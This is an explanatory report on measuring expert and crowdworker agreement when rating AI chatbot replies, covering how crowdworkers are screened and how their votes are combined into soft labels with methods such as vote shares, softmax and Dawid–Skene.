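Agreement was higher still among three experts in chemical and biological safety. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave them 50 conversations in which an automated attacker pressed a model for dangerous information, and 50 answers to hazardous technical questions. The experts independently scored how well the model had resisted and how usable the dangerous content was. The ICC was 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harm. When they instead gave each item one of three verdicts, such as safe or unsafe, their kappas were 0.71 and 0.68.

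The subject being judged may explain some of the differences in agreement, but not all of them. Whether an answer contains a workable procedure is closer to a matter of fact than whether it is empathetic. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients, and Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of the standard American diagnostic manual in which clinicians diagnosing major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28. However, clinicians rating suicide risk reached 0.77. Within medicine, Borgohain and Mariathas compared 26 specialties and found no pair that differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed.

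The rubric probably affects agreement more than the subject's name suggests. The psychiatrists' instructions for boundaries allowed both A's standard and C's. A rule requiring every reply to state that it comes from an AI would have removed much of the gap, just as full guidelines raised agreement among the crowdworkers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. But A would have been applying C's rule while still thinking it too strict. The psychiatrist study's researchers raise the same objection to longer calibration, which they fear would measure conformity within the group.

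The choice of panel also matters, because replacing one of three experts can change the result substantially. The researchers deliberately picked psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations, and one of the three produced most of the gap on boundaries. The gap between A and C on boundaries covered 42% of the available range. The chemical and biological safety panel also had a strict member, whose average for resistance was about 11 points below the next expert's on a 100-point scale.

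A fourth explanation is that some studies used more varied items than others. Suppose that differences between experts contribute a variance of 100 to scores on a 100-point scale. If the items range from harmless to catastrophic and have a variance of 900, the ICC is 900/1,000, or 0.90. If the items are all of similar quality and have a variance of 25, the same differences between experts produce an ICC of 25/125, or 0.20. Jin and colleagues' 50 conversations included ones that their automated judge called safe, borderline and unsafe. The psychiatrists rated replies from four commercial models, and many of their scores bunched together. The variety of the replies therefore explains some of the contrast between 0.09 and 0.91.

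None of the studies varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so their relative importance is unknown. An experiment that gave the same psychiatrists both a loose and a specific rubric, on replies of widely varying quality, would resolve much of this uncertainty. But a low agreement coefficient from one panel doesn't show that experts in the field as a whole can't agree.

### Stable opinions and wavering

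Two experts may disagree because they hold different views, or because one or both could have answered either way. Asking the same expert about the same item twice helps to distinguish these causes. The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so their ratings don't allow this check, although C gave the same score for boundaries 332 times, which looks like a settled policy.

In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026), five procurement experts sorted sentences from commercial documents into four categories according to how, if at all, each sentence made a case for buying something. Each expert labelled 62 sentences twice, and the two answers matched 71% to 90% of the time, depending on the expert. Agreement between experts, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.28.

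The two figures use different scales but can be compared roughly. A kappa of 0.28 would mean that two experts agreed on 46% of sentences if the four categories were equally common, or on 57% if one category were common enough to raise chance agreement to 40%. In both cases, the experts agreed with themselves more often than with each other. If they had all held the same view and only wavered in applying it, they would have contradicted each other no more often than themselves. A good part of the disagreement therefore came from stable differences between experts, unless the experts remembered their first answers.

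Still, the least consistent expert changed more than a quarter of their labels on repeated items. The experts' changes were concentrated in sentences that fitted several categories, such as a claim that a product is both fast and pleasant to use. On such sentences, even one expert has something like a label distribution, and each answer is one draw from it. A panel's 3–2 split could come from five people with firm views or from five people who are all unsure. The soft label would be the same, but asking the same people again would be likely to change who dissents only if they were unsure.

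### What a small panel reveals about its profession

Suppose two of three psychiatrists call a reply unsafe. The natural estimate is that two-thirds of psychiatrists would agree, but the data are compatible with almost any share. An exact 95% interval runs between two values of p, the share of the profession who would say "unsafe". At the lower end, the chance of getting two or more "unsafe" votes from three people is 2.5%:

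3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.09

At the upper end, the chance of getting two or fewer is 2.5%:

1 − p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99

The interval is therefore about 9% to 99%. Larger panels narrow it slowly:

| Experts who say "unsafe" | 95% interval for the profession |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 20 of 30 | 47% to 83% |
| 200 of 300 | 61% to 72% |

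Even the unanimous panel of five in the antidepressant example could have come from a profession that is split almost evenly. These intervals also assume that the experts are a random sample of their profession. The three psychiatrists had all trained in the United States, and the researchers had picked them for their differences, which adds error that the intervals don't include.

Having the same experts rate more items doesn't show how other experts would rate them. The psychiatrists' ratings of 360 replies yielded a pooled ICC of 0.27 with a narrow interval, from 0.25 to 0.29, but that interval doesn't show how three other psychiatrists would have scored the same replies. Jin and colleagues' intervals have the same limitation, because they resampled the items and not the experts. HealthBench had enough physicians to estimate a profession's distribution fairly well on some replies, but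 it spread them across so many replies that the typical case got two labels.

### A ceiling for crowds, or a reason to drop the standard?

A rater can agree with an expert more closely than experts agree with one another. If each expert's score is a shared signal plus independent noise, and two experts' scores correlate at 0.41, a rater who captured the signal perfectly would correlate with a single expert at √0.41, or 0.64. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* reports a correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings and 0.49 between an automated judge's ratings and a clinician's. Jin and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that their automated judge can't track the experts' consensus more closely than the experts track each other. A crowd's average could also match an expert more closely than another expert does, because averaging reduces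 noise.

The ceiling applies even less to label distributions, because two groups' distributions can match even when the individuals within them agree very little. But three or five psychiatrists are too few to show how opinion divides across their profession, which limits the comparison.

The other response is to stop treating experts as the standard. The psychiatrist study doesn't go that far, but it notes that averaging A's and C's scores produces a number that reflects neither view, and that choosing whose views to average is a policy decision. It adds that patients, carers and community health workers may have equally serious views about what an AI system should do. This is persuasive on boundaries, because medical training doesn't determine whether a chatbot should keep reminding people that it is not a professional. The people it reminds have at least as good a claim to decide that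 as psychiatrists do.

The argument doesn't apply to everything experts judge. Few crowdworkers could tell whether a laboratory procedure would work, and the experts who could tell largely agreed with one another. The HealthBench physicians disagreed more often when a prompt left out facts they needed, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a question is about values.

When experts still disagree once they have the facts, the psychiatrist study recommends asking them to state their clinical approach before they start rating and keeping their ratings separate. A developer could then see that a reply meets expert A's standard but not expert C's, and would have to choose openly between the two standards.

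## How are crowdworkers screened, and does screening remove dissenting opinions?

Before comparing crowdworkers with experts, researchers usually screen the workers, often in several rounds, mainly to remove people who click without reading. But a careless worker and a careful one with an unusual opinion can give similar labels, and some common screening methods remove both.

### From sign-up to removal

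Projects usually screen workers first by their record on the platform. For *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) admitted only Mechanical Turk workers who had completed at least 100 tasks and had more than 98% of their work approved. This filter costs nothing, but it may not achieve much. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Kummerfeld that found no clear relation between such thresholds and the quality of the work. An approval rate also reflects the decisions of earlier project managers. If some of them rejected workers for disagreeing, as the managers in Zhang and co-authors' study did, a high threshold excludes those workers from later projects too.

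A qualification test is more direct. Applicants label a few items, and the project admits those whose answers match a key or satisfy an expert. Some projects also train workers by explaining the guidelines and going over their mistakes. Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, combined the two. They needed people to look at AI-generated images of words with several meanings, such as "crane", and mark which meanings each image showed. Applicants did five training tasks and then a 21-question exam, all with unambiguous answers:

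| Stage | Workers |
|---|---|
| Began the training tasks | 7,765 |
| Got at least three of five right | 6,477 |
| Finished the exam | 5,297 |
| Got at least 18 of 21 right | 1,138 |

Only 15% of those who started were admitted, and some who failed were probably competent. A worker who gets 85% of such questions right in the long run has only a 61% chance of scoring 18 or more on a given exam, and one who gets 90% right has an 85% chance. These failures reduce the number of workers without necessarily changing the mix of opinions, since the questions had clear answers.

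Training can affect opinions more. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement. Higher agreement is useful when workers are applying a written rule, but on questions of opinion it may reflect the same conformity that researchers in the psychiatrist study feared longer calibration would produce.

Once the work begins, researchers use attention checks to catch workers who aren't reading. A typical check is an instruction to select a particular answer, whatever the item. Researchers can also use timing. Kaskov and colleagues temporarily blocked anyone who labelled an image in under a second. They also mixed in gold questions, which look like ordinary items but have known answers. Each new task had a 10% chance of being a gold question, and wrong answers led to a block. This removed 455 workers. The paper reports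 a total workforce of 1,436, which is more than the number who passed the exam, and doesn't explain the difference.

Even a very accurate worker is at some risk of being blocked, because each hidden question is another chance to make a mistake. The workforce answered 57,822 hidden questions, about 40 per person. If a single mistake was enough for a block, a worker who was right 99% of the time would have had a one-in-three chance of being blocked within 40 questions. The risk would be far higher if the answers were matters of opinion. A careful worker who agrees with the answer key on 80% of disputed items has an 11% chance of matching it ten times in a row.

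The final step is to remove workers based on how they labelled the ordinary items. Klie and colleagues describe one version, which measures how far each worker deviates from the majority. Projects can also discard items on which workers disagree. Kaskov and colleagues collected between three and nine answers per image and required 60% to 70% of them to match exactly. They dropped 9,496 of their 104,450 images for falling short, which removed the images people disagreed about most.

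Published papers often leave these steps out. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about 300 of which used human annotators. Among those, they found the following:

| Step | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Filter on platform record | 26% |
| Qualification test | 18% |
| Training | 18% |
| Control questions with known answers | 9% |
| Removing annotators for poor work | 13% |
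| Filtering by time taken | 3% |

About half of the papers reported no measure for selecting or managing annotators. Some of the datasets were labelled by experts, so papers with crowdsourced datasets probably reported such measures more often. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract similar details from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described 2,667 annotation tasks and reported annotator training for 18.7% of them. Papers that used human judgements to evaluate a model's output reported less about quality control than papers that built datasets, which makes human grades of AI replies harder to interpret. Some researchers may have screened workers without reporting it.

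### What careless workers do to a distribution

Skipping screening altogether would be a mistake. Let p be the share of attentive raters who would call a reply unsafe, s the share of careless workers in the crowd, and r the share of careless workers who click "unsafe". Then, on average:

observed share = (1 − s)p + sr

Suppose 90% of attentive raters would call a reply unsafe and a fifth of the crowd is careless. If the careless workers choose between "safe" and "unsafe" at random, the observed share of "unsafe" labels is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. If they always click "safe", it is 72%. Recruiting more people from the same pool doesn't reduce this error, because the proportion of careless workers stays about the same.

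Random clicking changes the measured share of "unsafe" labels by s × |p − r| on average, where s is the share of workers who click at random, p is the share of attentive workers who would choose "unsafe", and r is the share of random clicks that land on it. If r is 50%, the error is largest when attentive workers agree and averages zero when they split evenly. For a harmless reply that only 2% of attentive workers would call unsafe, having a fifth of the crowd click at random raises the measured share to 11.6%, which a developer could mistake for a real minority concern.

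Removing attentive raters can distort the results as badly as keeping careless ones. Suppose 20 attentive raters judge a reply, and 14 call it safe and six call it unsafe. If a manager drops the four raters furthest from the majority, all four will be dissenters, and the unsafe share will fall from 30% to 12.5%. Dropping them would have been right if they had been clicking "unsafe" on everything, but the manager can't tell that from the 20 votes alone.

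### Three ways to score a worker

Managers can screen workers better by looking at each worker's labels across many items. Three established methods turn those labels into a score, and managers then remove the workers with the lowest scores.

In a hypothetical example, 21 workers label the same 100 replies as safe or unsafe. Twenty of them read carefully and agree that 25 replies are safe and 25 are unsafe. They disagree on the other 50, which 14 lenient workers call safe and six strict workers call unsafe. The last worker clicks "safe" every time without reading.

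The simplest score is a worker's average Cohen's kappa with every other worker. Two lenient workers have a kappa of 1, as do two strict ones. A lenient worker and a strict worker agree on 50% of the replies, against 37.5% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.2. The clicker has a kappa of 0 with everyone. Averaged over all 20 colleagues, a lenient worker's kappa is 0.71 and a strict worker's is 0.39, mostly because fewer workers are strict.

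Hovy and co-authors introduced MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) in 2013. It is a statistical model in which every item has one true label. Each worker has a competence θ, the probability of giving the true label on purpose. The rest of the time, the worker is assumed to be spamming and picks a label according to a personal habit, ζ. The probability that a worker gives label a when the true label is t is:

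P(a | t) = θ × [a = t] + (1 − θ) × ζ(a)

The bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The software isn't given the true labels, so it estimates them together with θ and ζ by searching for values that make the observed labels likely. In the example, the estimated true labels would be the majority's, which makes 75 replies safe. The six strict workers called 50 of those 75 unsafe. The best fit gives them a competence of one-third and a habit of always clicking "unsafe", so these careful workers are classed as spammers who read only a third of the replies.

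CrowdTruth, which Aroyo and Welty developed, was designed with ambiguity in mind. A worker's quality score is the product of two kinds of agreement. One is the average similarity between the worker's labels and each colleague's. The other is the similarity between the worker's labels and the combined labels of everyone else, with similarity measured as the cosine of the angle between lists of votes. Disagreement on an unclear item costs less than disagreement on a clear one, and agreement with a high-scoring colleague counts for more. Because the scores depend on one another, the software recalculates them until they settle. The table gives the values for the first round, with all colleagues weighted equally and the clarity of a reply measured by the share of pairs of workers who agree on it:

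| Worker | Average kappa | MACE competence | CrowdTruth, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Strict | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Always clicks "safe" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The clicker ranks last on all three measures, so a manager who removes only one worker will remove the right one whichever measure they use. The strict workers rank just above the clicker. Removing four people cuts the share of workers who label disputed replies unsafe from 6 in 21 to 3 in 17, and removing seven makes the crowd unanimous.

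The CrowdTruth score separates the clicker from the strict workers least clearly, because the clicker always chooses the most popular label and so matches the majority on 75 of the 100 replies. Without the allowance for unclear replies, the clicker would score 0.43 and the strict workers 0.40, so the strict workers would be removed first.

### The methods tried on known spammers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether screening real workers removes dissenting opinions. They needed datasets in which several people had labelled each item and the creators had recorded which workers they considered spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. Many had no such record, and some researchers had lost the spammers' responses.

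One was DICES-350, the set of chatbot conversations described earlier. The other was a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their experience of the platform, where a range of opinions is exactly what the researchers wanted. Fleisig and colleagues scored every worker with each method, removed the lowest scorers in growing numbers and compared the results with removing people at random. They measured accuracy as the share of workers correctly classified as spammers or genuine:

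| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Items and scale | 350 items, 3 points | 16 questions, 7 points |
| Workers | 123 | 207 |
| Flagged as spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Accuracy if nobody is removed | 85% | 81% |
| Average kappa and MACE | Better than removing nobody when under 10% are removed | Never better |
| CrowdTruth | Quickly worse | Never better |

Removing nobody already classifies every genuine worker correctly. Each spammer removed adds one correct classification and each genuine worker removed takes one away, so accuracy improves only if more than half of those removed are spammers. On the survey, therefore, no method ever removed more spammers than genuine workers. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Soberón and co-authors that reports 88% accuracy for CrowdTruth. That figure means little unless we know the share of spammers in the data, since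 removing nobody scores 85% on DICES-350.

Accuracy on DICES-350 peaked when Fleisig and colleagues removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of workers, or two to five people. Beyond that, the methods increasingly removed genuine workers, and the spread of opinion narrowed. They measured this spread by entropy, which is higher when votes are divided more evenly across the labels. CrowdTruth lowered the average entropy per item fastest, while MACE and average kappa lowered it less. Removing people at random did not have this effect, so the narrowing came from who was removed, not from having fewer raters.

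For label distributions, the most relevant measure is how far the filtered labels are from those of genuine workers. For each item, Fleisig and colleagues compared the average label after filtering with the average label from all unflagged workers. On the survey, the gap changed little while they removed under 5% of workers, then grew with every method as they removed more. On DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other two methods. Kullback–Leibler divergence stayed fairly steady on the survey before eventually rising, but fluctuated widely on DICES-350.

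### Spammers who always give the same answer

The methods did poorly partly because real spammers didn't behave as expected. Researchers have long disagreed about whether spammers click randomly or repeat patterns. In these two datasets, most flagged workers couldn't be told apart from genuine ones by their labels. The few who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, varied their answers unusually little. MACE caught many of them, while CrowdTruth caught only some.

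Fleisig and colleagues tested MACE, average kappa and CrowdTruth by adding artificial spammers. When the spammers answered at random, all three methods worked well, and accuracy was highest when the number of workers removed equalled the number of spammers. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, MACE still identified them perfectly on DICES-350, but average kappa and CrowdTruth did poorly. On the survey, every method did worse than removing nobody. Most of the survey's questions had the same most common answer, so a spammer who always gave it looked highly competent.

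Fleisig and colleagues attribute the failures of kappa and CrowdTruth to the high agreement workers can get by always giving the same popular answer. This explains CrowdTruth's failure better than kappa's. As in the invented crowd, a worker who never varies their answer has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone who does, so they should outrank only workers whose average kappa is negative. When two spammers give the same fixed answer, the kappa formula divides zero by zero, and the ranking may depend on how the software handles that. The kappa result is therefore less safe to generalize than the CrowdTruth result.

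They advise removing fewer than 5% of workers based on labelling behaviour. That would remove at most six of the 19 flagged workers in DICES-350 and ten of the 40 in the survey, which limits the harm to genuine opinion but leaves most of the spam in place. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the labels, such as time taken, past acceptance rates and test questions with clear answers.

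Two datasets are weak evidence for an exact threshold, and a crowd with far more spam might need a higher one. The spammer flags are also uncertain, because the datasets' creators inferred them from manual checks, attention checks and labelling behaviour, without confirmation. If they flagged some honest people for their unusual labels, removing those people would count as a success for the methods. Whatever the exact threshold, a method that ranks workers by their agreement with others will eventually remove people who disagree for good reasons if it removes enough workers.

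### Checks that don't refer to the majority

Managers can also screen workers for consistency. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried this in an experiment comparing two versions of an image generation system, one given the original prompt and the other given the same words in scrambled order. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers estimated the percentage chance that the first system was better than the second, and separately the chance that the second was better than the first. The two answers should add up to about 100%. The researchers dropped anyone whose answers added up to more than 110% in any of four comparisons, along with people who weren't native English speakers or had submitted more than once. This left 29 of the 60 workers.

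The average preferences all favoured the unscrambled prompts both before and after filtering, but they were stronger afterwards because the remaining workers were more certain. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky see this as a benefit, and it may well be, since people who misunderstand percentages add noise. It is a concern for a study of label distributions, though, because a filter can change the strength of opinion even when the preferred option stays the same.

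The filter also excluded workers only when their two answers added up to too high a total. A worker who gave 60% to both questions failed, while one who gave 30% to both passed, although the second total is further from 100%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky report that the excluded workers were less willing to give a low chance to one system than a high chance to the other, but that partly follows from the rule. Excluding totals that are too low as well would be a fairer test of whether someone understands percentages.

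In another experiment by the same researchers, on stories written by AI systems and people, the instructions warned workers of rejection if "your answers are unusually different from other survey respondents". This was an odd incentive in an experiment meant to measure preferences. It gives workers who want to be paid a reason to guess what others will say, and any resulting conformity affects the data before a manager removes anyone. The paper doesn't compare workers who saw the warning with workers who didn't, so the size of the effect is unknown.

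Another check that ignores the majority measures how much a worker's own labels vary. In the invented crowd, the lenient workers called 25 of the 100 replies unsafe and the strict workers called 75 unsafe. Each of these workers' labels has an entropy of 0.81 bits, while the clicker's entropy is 0. Screening on entropy would therefore remove the clicker and keep all the strict workers. This fits what Fleisig and colleagues found about identifiable spammers. The check only works if the set includes some clearly safe and some clearly unsafe replies, since an honest worker who sees 100 harmless replies should label them all the same way.

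### Who fails an attention check?

Attention checks can change the label distribution if some groups fail them more often than others, even though the checks don't directly depend on opinion. Fleisig and colleagues cite Gadiraju and co-authors, who stress that genuine workers can fail for innocuous reasons. A worker might be labelling on a small phone screen, reading in a second language or looking after a child.

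Suppose half of a crowd is under 40 and half is older. Of the younger workers, 50% pass the checks and 80% would call a reply unsafe. Of the older workers, 90% pass and 40% would call it unsafe. In the whole crowd, 60% would call the reply unsafe. Among those who pass, the share is (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4) / 0.70, or 54%. The share changes only because the groups differ in both pass rate and opinion.

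This bias is easier to correct than the one from agreement scores. If the researcher knows each worker's age, they can give more weight to the younger workers who passed and bring the share back to 60%. This assumes that the younger workers who failed would have answered like those who passed. Reweighting can't correct the bias if an agreement filter has removed everyone who held a particular view.

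The number of checks also affects who is excluded. A worker who passes each check 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten. Requiring a perfect record therefore penalises people for staying longer. Allowing one or two failures would still exclude those who never read anything.

### Admitting workers who agree with experts

Researchers often use gold questions to admit workers who match experts' labels, then report that the crowd's labels match the experts'. The admission test produces part of that match. This screening is reasonable for a prescriptive task with a clear rule, because it selects people who can apply the rule, but for a question of opinion it selects people who share the experts' opinion.

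Even a short test can exclude most workers who often disagree with the experts' majority. Suppose 60% of workers are strict and label a certain kind of disputed reply unsafe 90% of the time, while the other 40% are lenient and label it unsafe 30% of the time. Before screening, 66% of the crowd's labels on such replies are "unsafe". A qualification test contains five of these replies. Most experts labelled each one "unsafe", and applicants must match at least four of the five labels. About 92% of strict workers pass, but only 3% of lenient workers do. The admitted workers are 98% strict, and they label 89% of similar replies unsafe.

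If the experts also split 66% to 34% on these replies, the unscreened crowd would match their distribution exactly. The test would move the crowd's distribution 23 percentage points away from the experts', even though the admitted workers would match the experts' majority label more often.

The researcher could avoid this by building the test from replies that ordinary readers can judge and on which nearly all of the experts agree, like the unambiguous images in Kaskov and colleagues' exam. That would still exclude people who can't follow the instructions. But workers' answers to clear questions may not predict their answers to hard ones. Even the image task has hard cases. Kaskov and colleagues suggest that a picture of tree bark with an animal resembling a cat could count as showing both meanings of "bark", because the animal might remind people of a barking dog. A worker could answer every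 exam question correctly and still reasonably reject that reading.

Researchers can find out how much of a match with expert labels comes from selection by having rejected applicants label the study items too, or at least a random sample of them. If their labels look like random clicks, the test removed noise. If they agree closely with one another on a different answer, and their labels vary sensibly from item to item, the test probably removed an opinion. This check requires keeping the labels of rejected applicants, and the shortage of usable datasets in Fleisig and colleagues' study suggests that many researchers don't.

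### Answers taken from a language model

A worker can also paste each item into a chatbot and submit its answer. This distorts the crowd's distribution as other spam does, except that the copied answer changes from item to item. If 60% of attentive people would call a reply unsafe, but 30% of the crowd copies a chatbot that labels it safe, the observed share of unsafe labels is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the majority label changes to safe. If the chatbot labels the reply unsafe, the share is 72%.

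Copied answers are hard to remove with the methods above. Suppose three people in the invented crowd use a chatbot that labels every reply as a lenient worker would. All three methods would score them as highly as the lenient workers, who read everything, and above the strict ones. A manager who removed the lowest-ranked workers first would remove every strict worker before any copier. Checking for high-entropy answer patterns wouldn't identify the copiers either, because the chatbot's labels vary sensibly with the replies.

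Hidden gold questions with clear answers have a similar weakness, since a capable chatbot can answer many of the questions that an ordinary worker can. Timing may help a little. Workers in Kaskov and colleagues' study spent an average of 3.8 seconds on each image, and copying a task into a chatbot by hand would take longer, so workers gain little from using one on simple clicking tasks. They are more tempted to use one when they must explain their answers, which is a problem for methods that depend on those explanations, such as Weber-Genzel and colleagues'.

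Copying also makes a crowd look larger than it is. If thirty workers submit the same answer from the same chatbot, they contribute only one opinion, and a confidence interval that counts them as thirty independent people will be too narrow. Fleisig and colleagues found that identifiable spammers vary their answers too little, but the study's two datasets come from papers published in 2023, so the finding may not describe workers who use chatbots today.

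Some projects introduce a similar distortion by showing workers a model's suggested label to save time. Let a be the share of workers who accept the suggestion without forming their own view. If 60% would call a reply unsafe unaided and the model suggests "safe", the observed share is (1 − a) × 60%. A project can measure a by showing the suggestion to a random half of its workers. If the unsafe share is 60% without the suggestion and 48% with it, then a is 20%, assuming the suggestion didn't also persuade people who had thought about the reply. The half who saw no suggestion still provide an undistorted distribution, so the only loss is the time suggestions would have saved them.

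## How are individual labels combined into a soft label?

After screening, a project has to turn the few votes on each item into a soft label. Suppose five workers judge whether a post is hateful, and three say yes and two say no. Taking the share of yes votes gives a soft label of 60% hateful, while two other common methods give 73% and 80%. The methods diverge further as more people vote, because they don't all estimate the same quantity.

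### Three votes against two

The simplest method divides the votes for each label by the total number of votes. With n(k) for the number of votes for label k:

share(k) = n(k) / Σ n

For the post, this gives 3/5, or 0.60. If the workers are a random sample of some group, the vote share is also an unbiased estimate of the proportion of that group who would choose the label. But with few votes, a label that some people in the group would have chosen can get a probability of zero because none of the sampled workers chose it.

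Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, compared vote shares with a method that avoids zeros, the softmax of the counts:

softmax(k) = exp(n(k)) / Σ exp(n)

Each vote multiplies a label's weight by e (about 2.72), and a label with no votes has a weight of 1. For the post, the label with three votes gets e³ / (e³ + e²), or 0.73.

The third method comes from a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The model assumes that each item has one true label and that workers sometimes mislabel it. Suppose each of the five workers is right 80% of the time, they vote independently, and half of all posts are hateful. If the post is hateful, the probability of these five votes is 0.8³ × 0.2², or 0.0205. If it isn't, the probability is 0.2³ × 0.8², or 0.0051. The votes are four times as likely if the post is hateful, so the probability that it is hateful,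 called the posterior, is 4/5, or 0.80.

Now suppose 100 workers vote and split 60 to 40:

| Method | 3 votes to 2 | 60 votes to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Softmax of the counts | 0.73 | Above 0.99999999 |
| Dawid–Skene posterior | 0.80 | Above 0.99999999 |

With two labels, the softmax and this posterior depend only on the difference between the two vote counts. A split of 60 to 40 therefore gives the same result as a unanimous 20 to 0, and 51 to 50 gives the same result as 3 to 2. The softmax is identical to a Dawid–Skene posterior for workers who are 73% accurate, so it implicitly relies on the same assumption.

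Uma and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which about 51 workers labelled each of 10,000 small images. One image shows a deer, but 33 workers called it a dog, 13 a deer and four a horse. The vote shares are 66%, 26% and 8%, but the softmax puts practically all the probability on "dog" and almost none on "deer", the correct answer.

### Confidence is not prevalence

If 60% of a group would call a post hateful, then as more of them vote, the vote share approaches 0.60 while the posterior approaches 1. This is because the posterior measures confidence that "hateful" is the one true label, not the share of people who hold that view.

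Confusing a posterior with a vote share can distort a comparison between a crowd and an expert panel. Suppose 100 workers and 100 experts both split 60 to 40. The workers' posterior under the Dawid–Skene model is close to 1, so comparing it with the experts' vote share gives a total variation distance of about 0.40, although the groups match exactly. If the workers still split 60 to 40 but the experts split 95 to 5, both posteriors are close to 1. The distance between them is then close to 0, although the vote shares differ by 35 percentage points.

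The posterior is more useful on prescriptive tasks, such as judging whether a post breaks a written rule. Such a question may well have a right answer, and a developer then wants to know how likely the majority is to be right. But the posterior is reliable only if its assumptions hold. If 10% of posts break the rule, a three-to-two vote that a post breaks it gives a posterior of 0.31 instead of 0.80.

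A 60–40 split is also evidence that the assumed accuracy is wrong. If 100 independent workers were each right 80% of the time, about 80 of them would agree, and a majority as small as 60 would almost never occur. *Peerannot* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2024) describes GLAD, a model that gives each item a difficulty so that workers can be less accurate on hard items. If their accuracy on this post fell to 60%, the posterior would be 0.60 for a 3–2 split, the same as the vote share, but still 0.9997 for a 60–40 split.

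### How the model learns who makes mistakes

The example took the workers' accuracy as given. In practice, the Dawid–Skene model estimates it from the votes, along with the true labels. Each worker j gets a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, in which π_j(a | k) is the probability that the worker answers a when the true label is k. The model also needs ρ(k), the share of items whose true label is k. If a_j is worker j's answer to an item, the posterior for that item is:

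P(true label = k) ∝ ρ(k) × Π π_j(a_j | k)

The product runs over everyone who labelled the item, and the results for all the labels are then scaled to add up to 1. Lefort and colleagues set out the estimation in four steps:

1. Take each item's majority label as a first guess at its true label.
2. Using those guesses, calculate how common each label is and how often each worker gives each answer when a given label is true.
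3. Put these rates into the formula to get new probabilities for each item's true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the fit stops improving.

The soft labels are the probabilities from the last round. The invented crowd from the discussion of screening shows how this method handles differences of opinion. That crowd had 14 lenient workers, six strict ones, and one who clicked "safe" every time. The lenient and strict workers disagreed on 50 of the 100 replies.

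In step 1, the majority makes 75 replies safe and 25 unsafe. In step 2, the lenient workers get an error rate of zero. The strict workers called 50 of the 75 "safe" replies unsafe, so the model estimates that they mislabel two-thirds of safe replies. The clicker says "safe" 100% of the time whichever label is true. Step 3 then produces the soft labels below, and further rounds don't change them:

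| Replies | Vote share for "unsafe" | Dawid–Skene probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 25 that all careful workers call unsafe | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 50 disputed | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 25 that everyone calls safe | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model completely removes the clicker's influence, because a vote that is equally likely under both labels has no effect on the posterior. The clear cases rise from 95% unsafe to 100%. But on the disputed replies, the model also removes the opinion of six careful people, because it can only explain their votes as errors. A project could therefore keep every strict worker through screening and still lose their views when it combines the labels.

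The result is exactly zero because the lenient workers never disagreed with the majority. Lefort and colleagues mention variants that put a prior on the error rates, which prevents estimates of exactly zero, and others that sort workers into groups with shared error rates. Grouping could separate the lenient workers from the strict ones, but one group's standard would still count as closer to the truth under the model. MACE has the same limitation.

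### Smoothing small samples

To deal with labels that got no votes, a project can add a few imaginary votes before calculating the shares. With N real votes, K possible labels and α imaginary votes for each label:

smoothed share(k) = (n(k) + α) / (N + Kα)

With α at 1, a vote of three to two gives a smoothed share of 4/7, or 0.57, and a vote of 60 to 40 gives 61/102, or 0.598. The imaginary votes matter less as real ones accumulate, so the smoothed share approaches the raw share of 0.60. With two labels, setting α to 1 means assuming, before anyone votes, that every possible share is equally likely.

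The softmax also keeps labels with no votes above zero, but it can give them a lot of weight. In one of Uma and colleagues' datasets, about five workers labelled each word in a set of tweets with one of 17 parts of speech. If five workers split 3 to 2, the softmax gives the two chosen labels 0.47 and 0.17 and spreads the other 0.35 over the 15 labels that nobody chose. However, none of the workers had chosen the gold label for 11% of the words, and models trained on softmax labels were slightly more accurate than models trained on vote shares, at 80.0% against 79.0%. On CIFAR-10H, which has 51 votes per image, vote shares did slightly better, at 66.6% against 65.5%.

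Smoothing improves some estimates and worsens others. If 60% of a group would call a post hateful, the share among five randomly chosen members is typically off by about 22 percentage points, and smoothing with α = 1 reduces this error to 16 points. But if only 2% would call it hateful, smoothing raises the typical error from 6 points to 14, because even when all five say "no", the smoothed share for "hateful" is 14%.

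A project can instead split the imaginary votes in the same proportions as all the votes in the dataset. If 10% of those are "hateful", it might add half a vote for "hateful" and 4.5 against. The post, which had three votes for "hateful" and two against, would then get a soft label of 3.5/10, or 0.35, and its majority label would change to "not hateful". This is sensible if the post resembles the rest of the dataset, but with so few real votes, much of the soft label comes from other posts.

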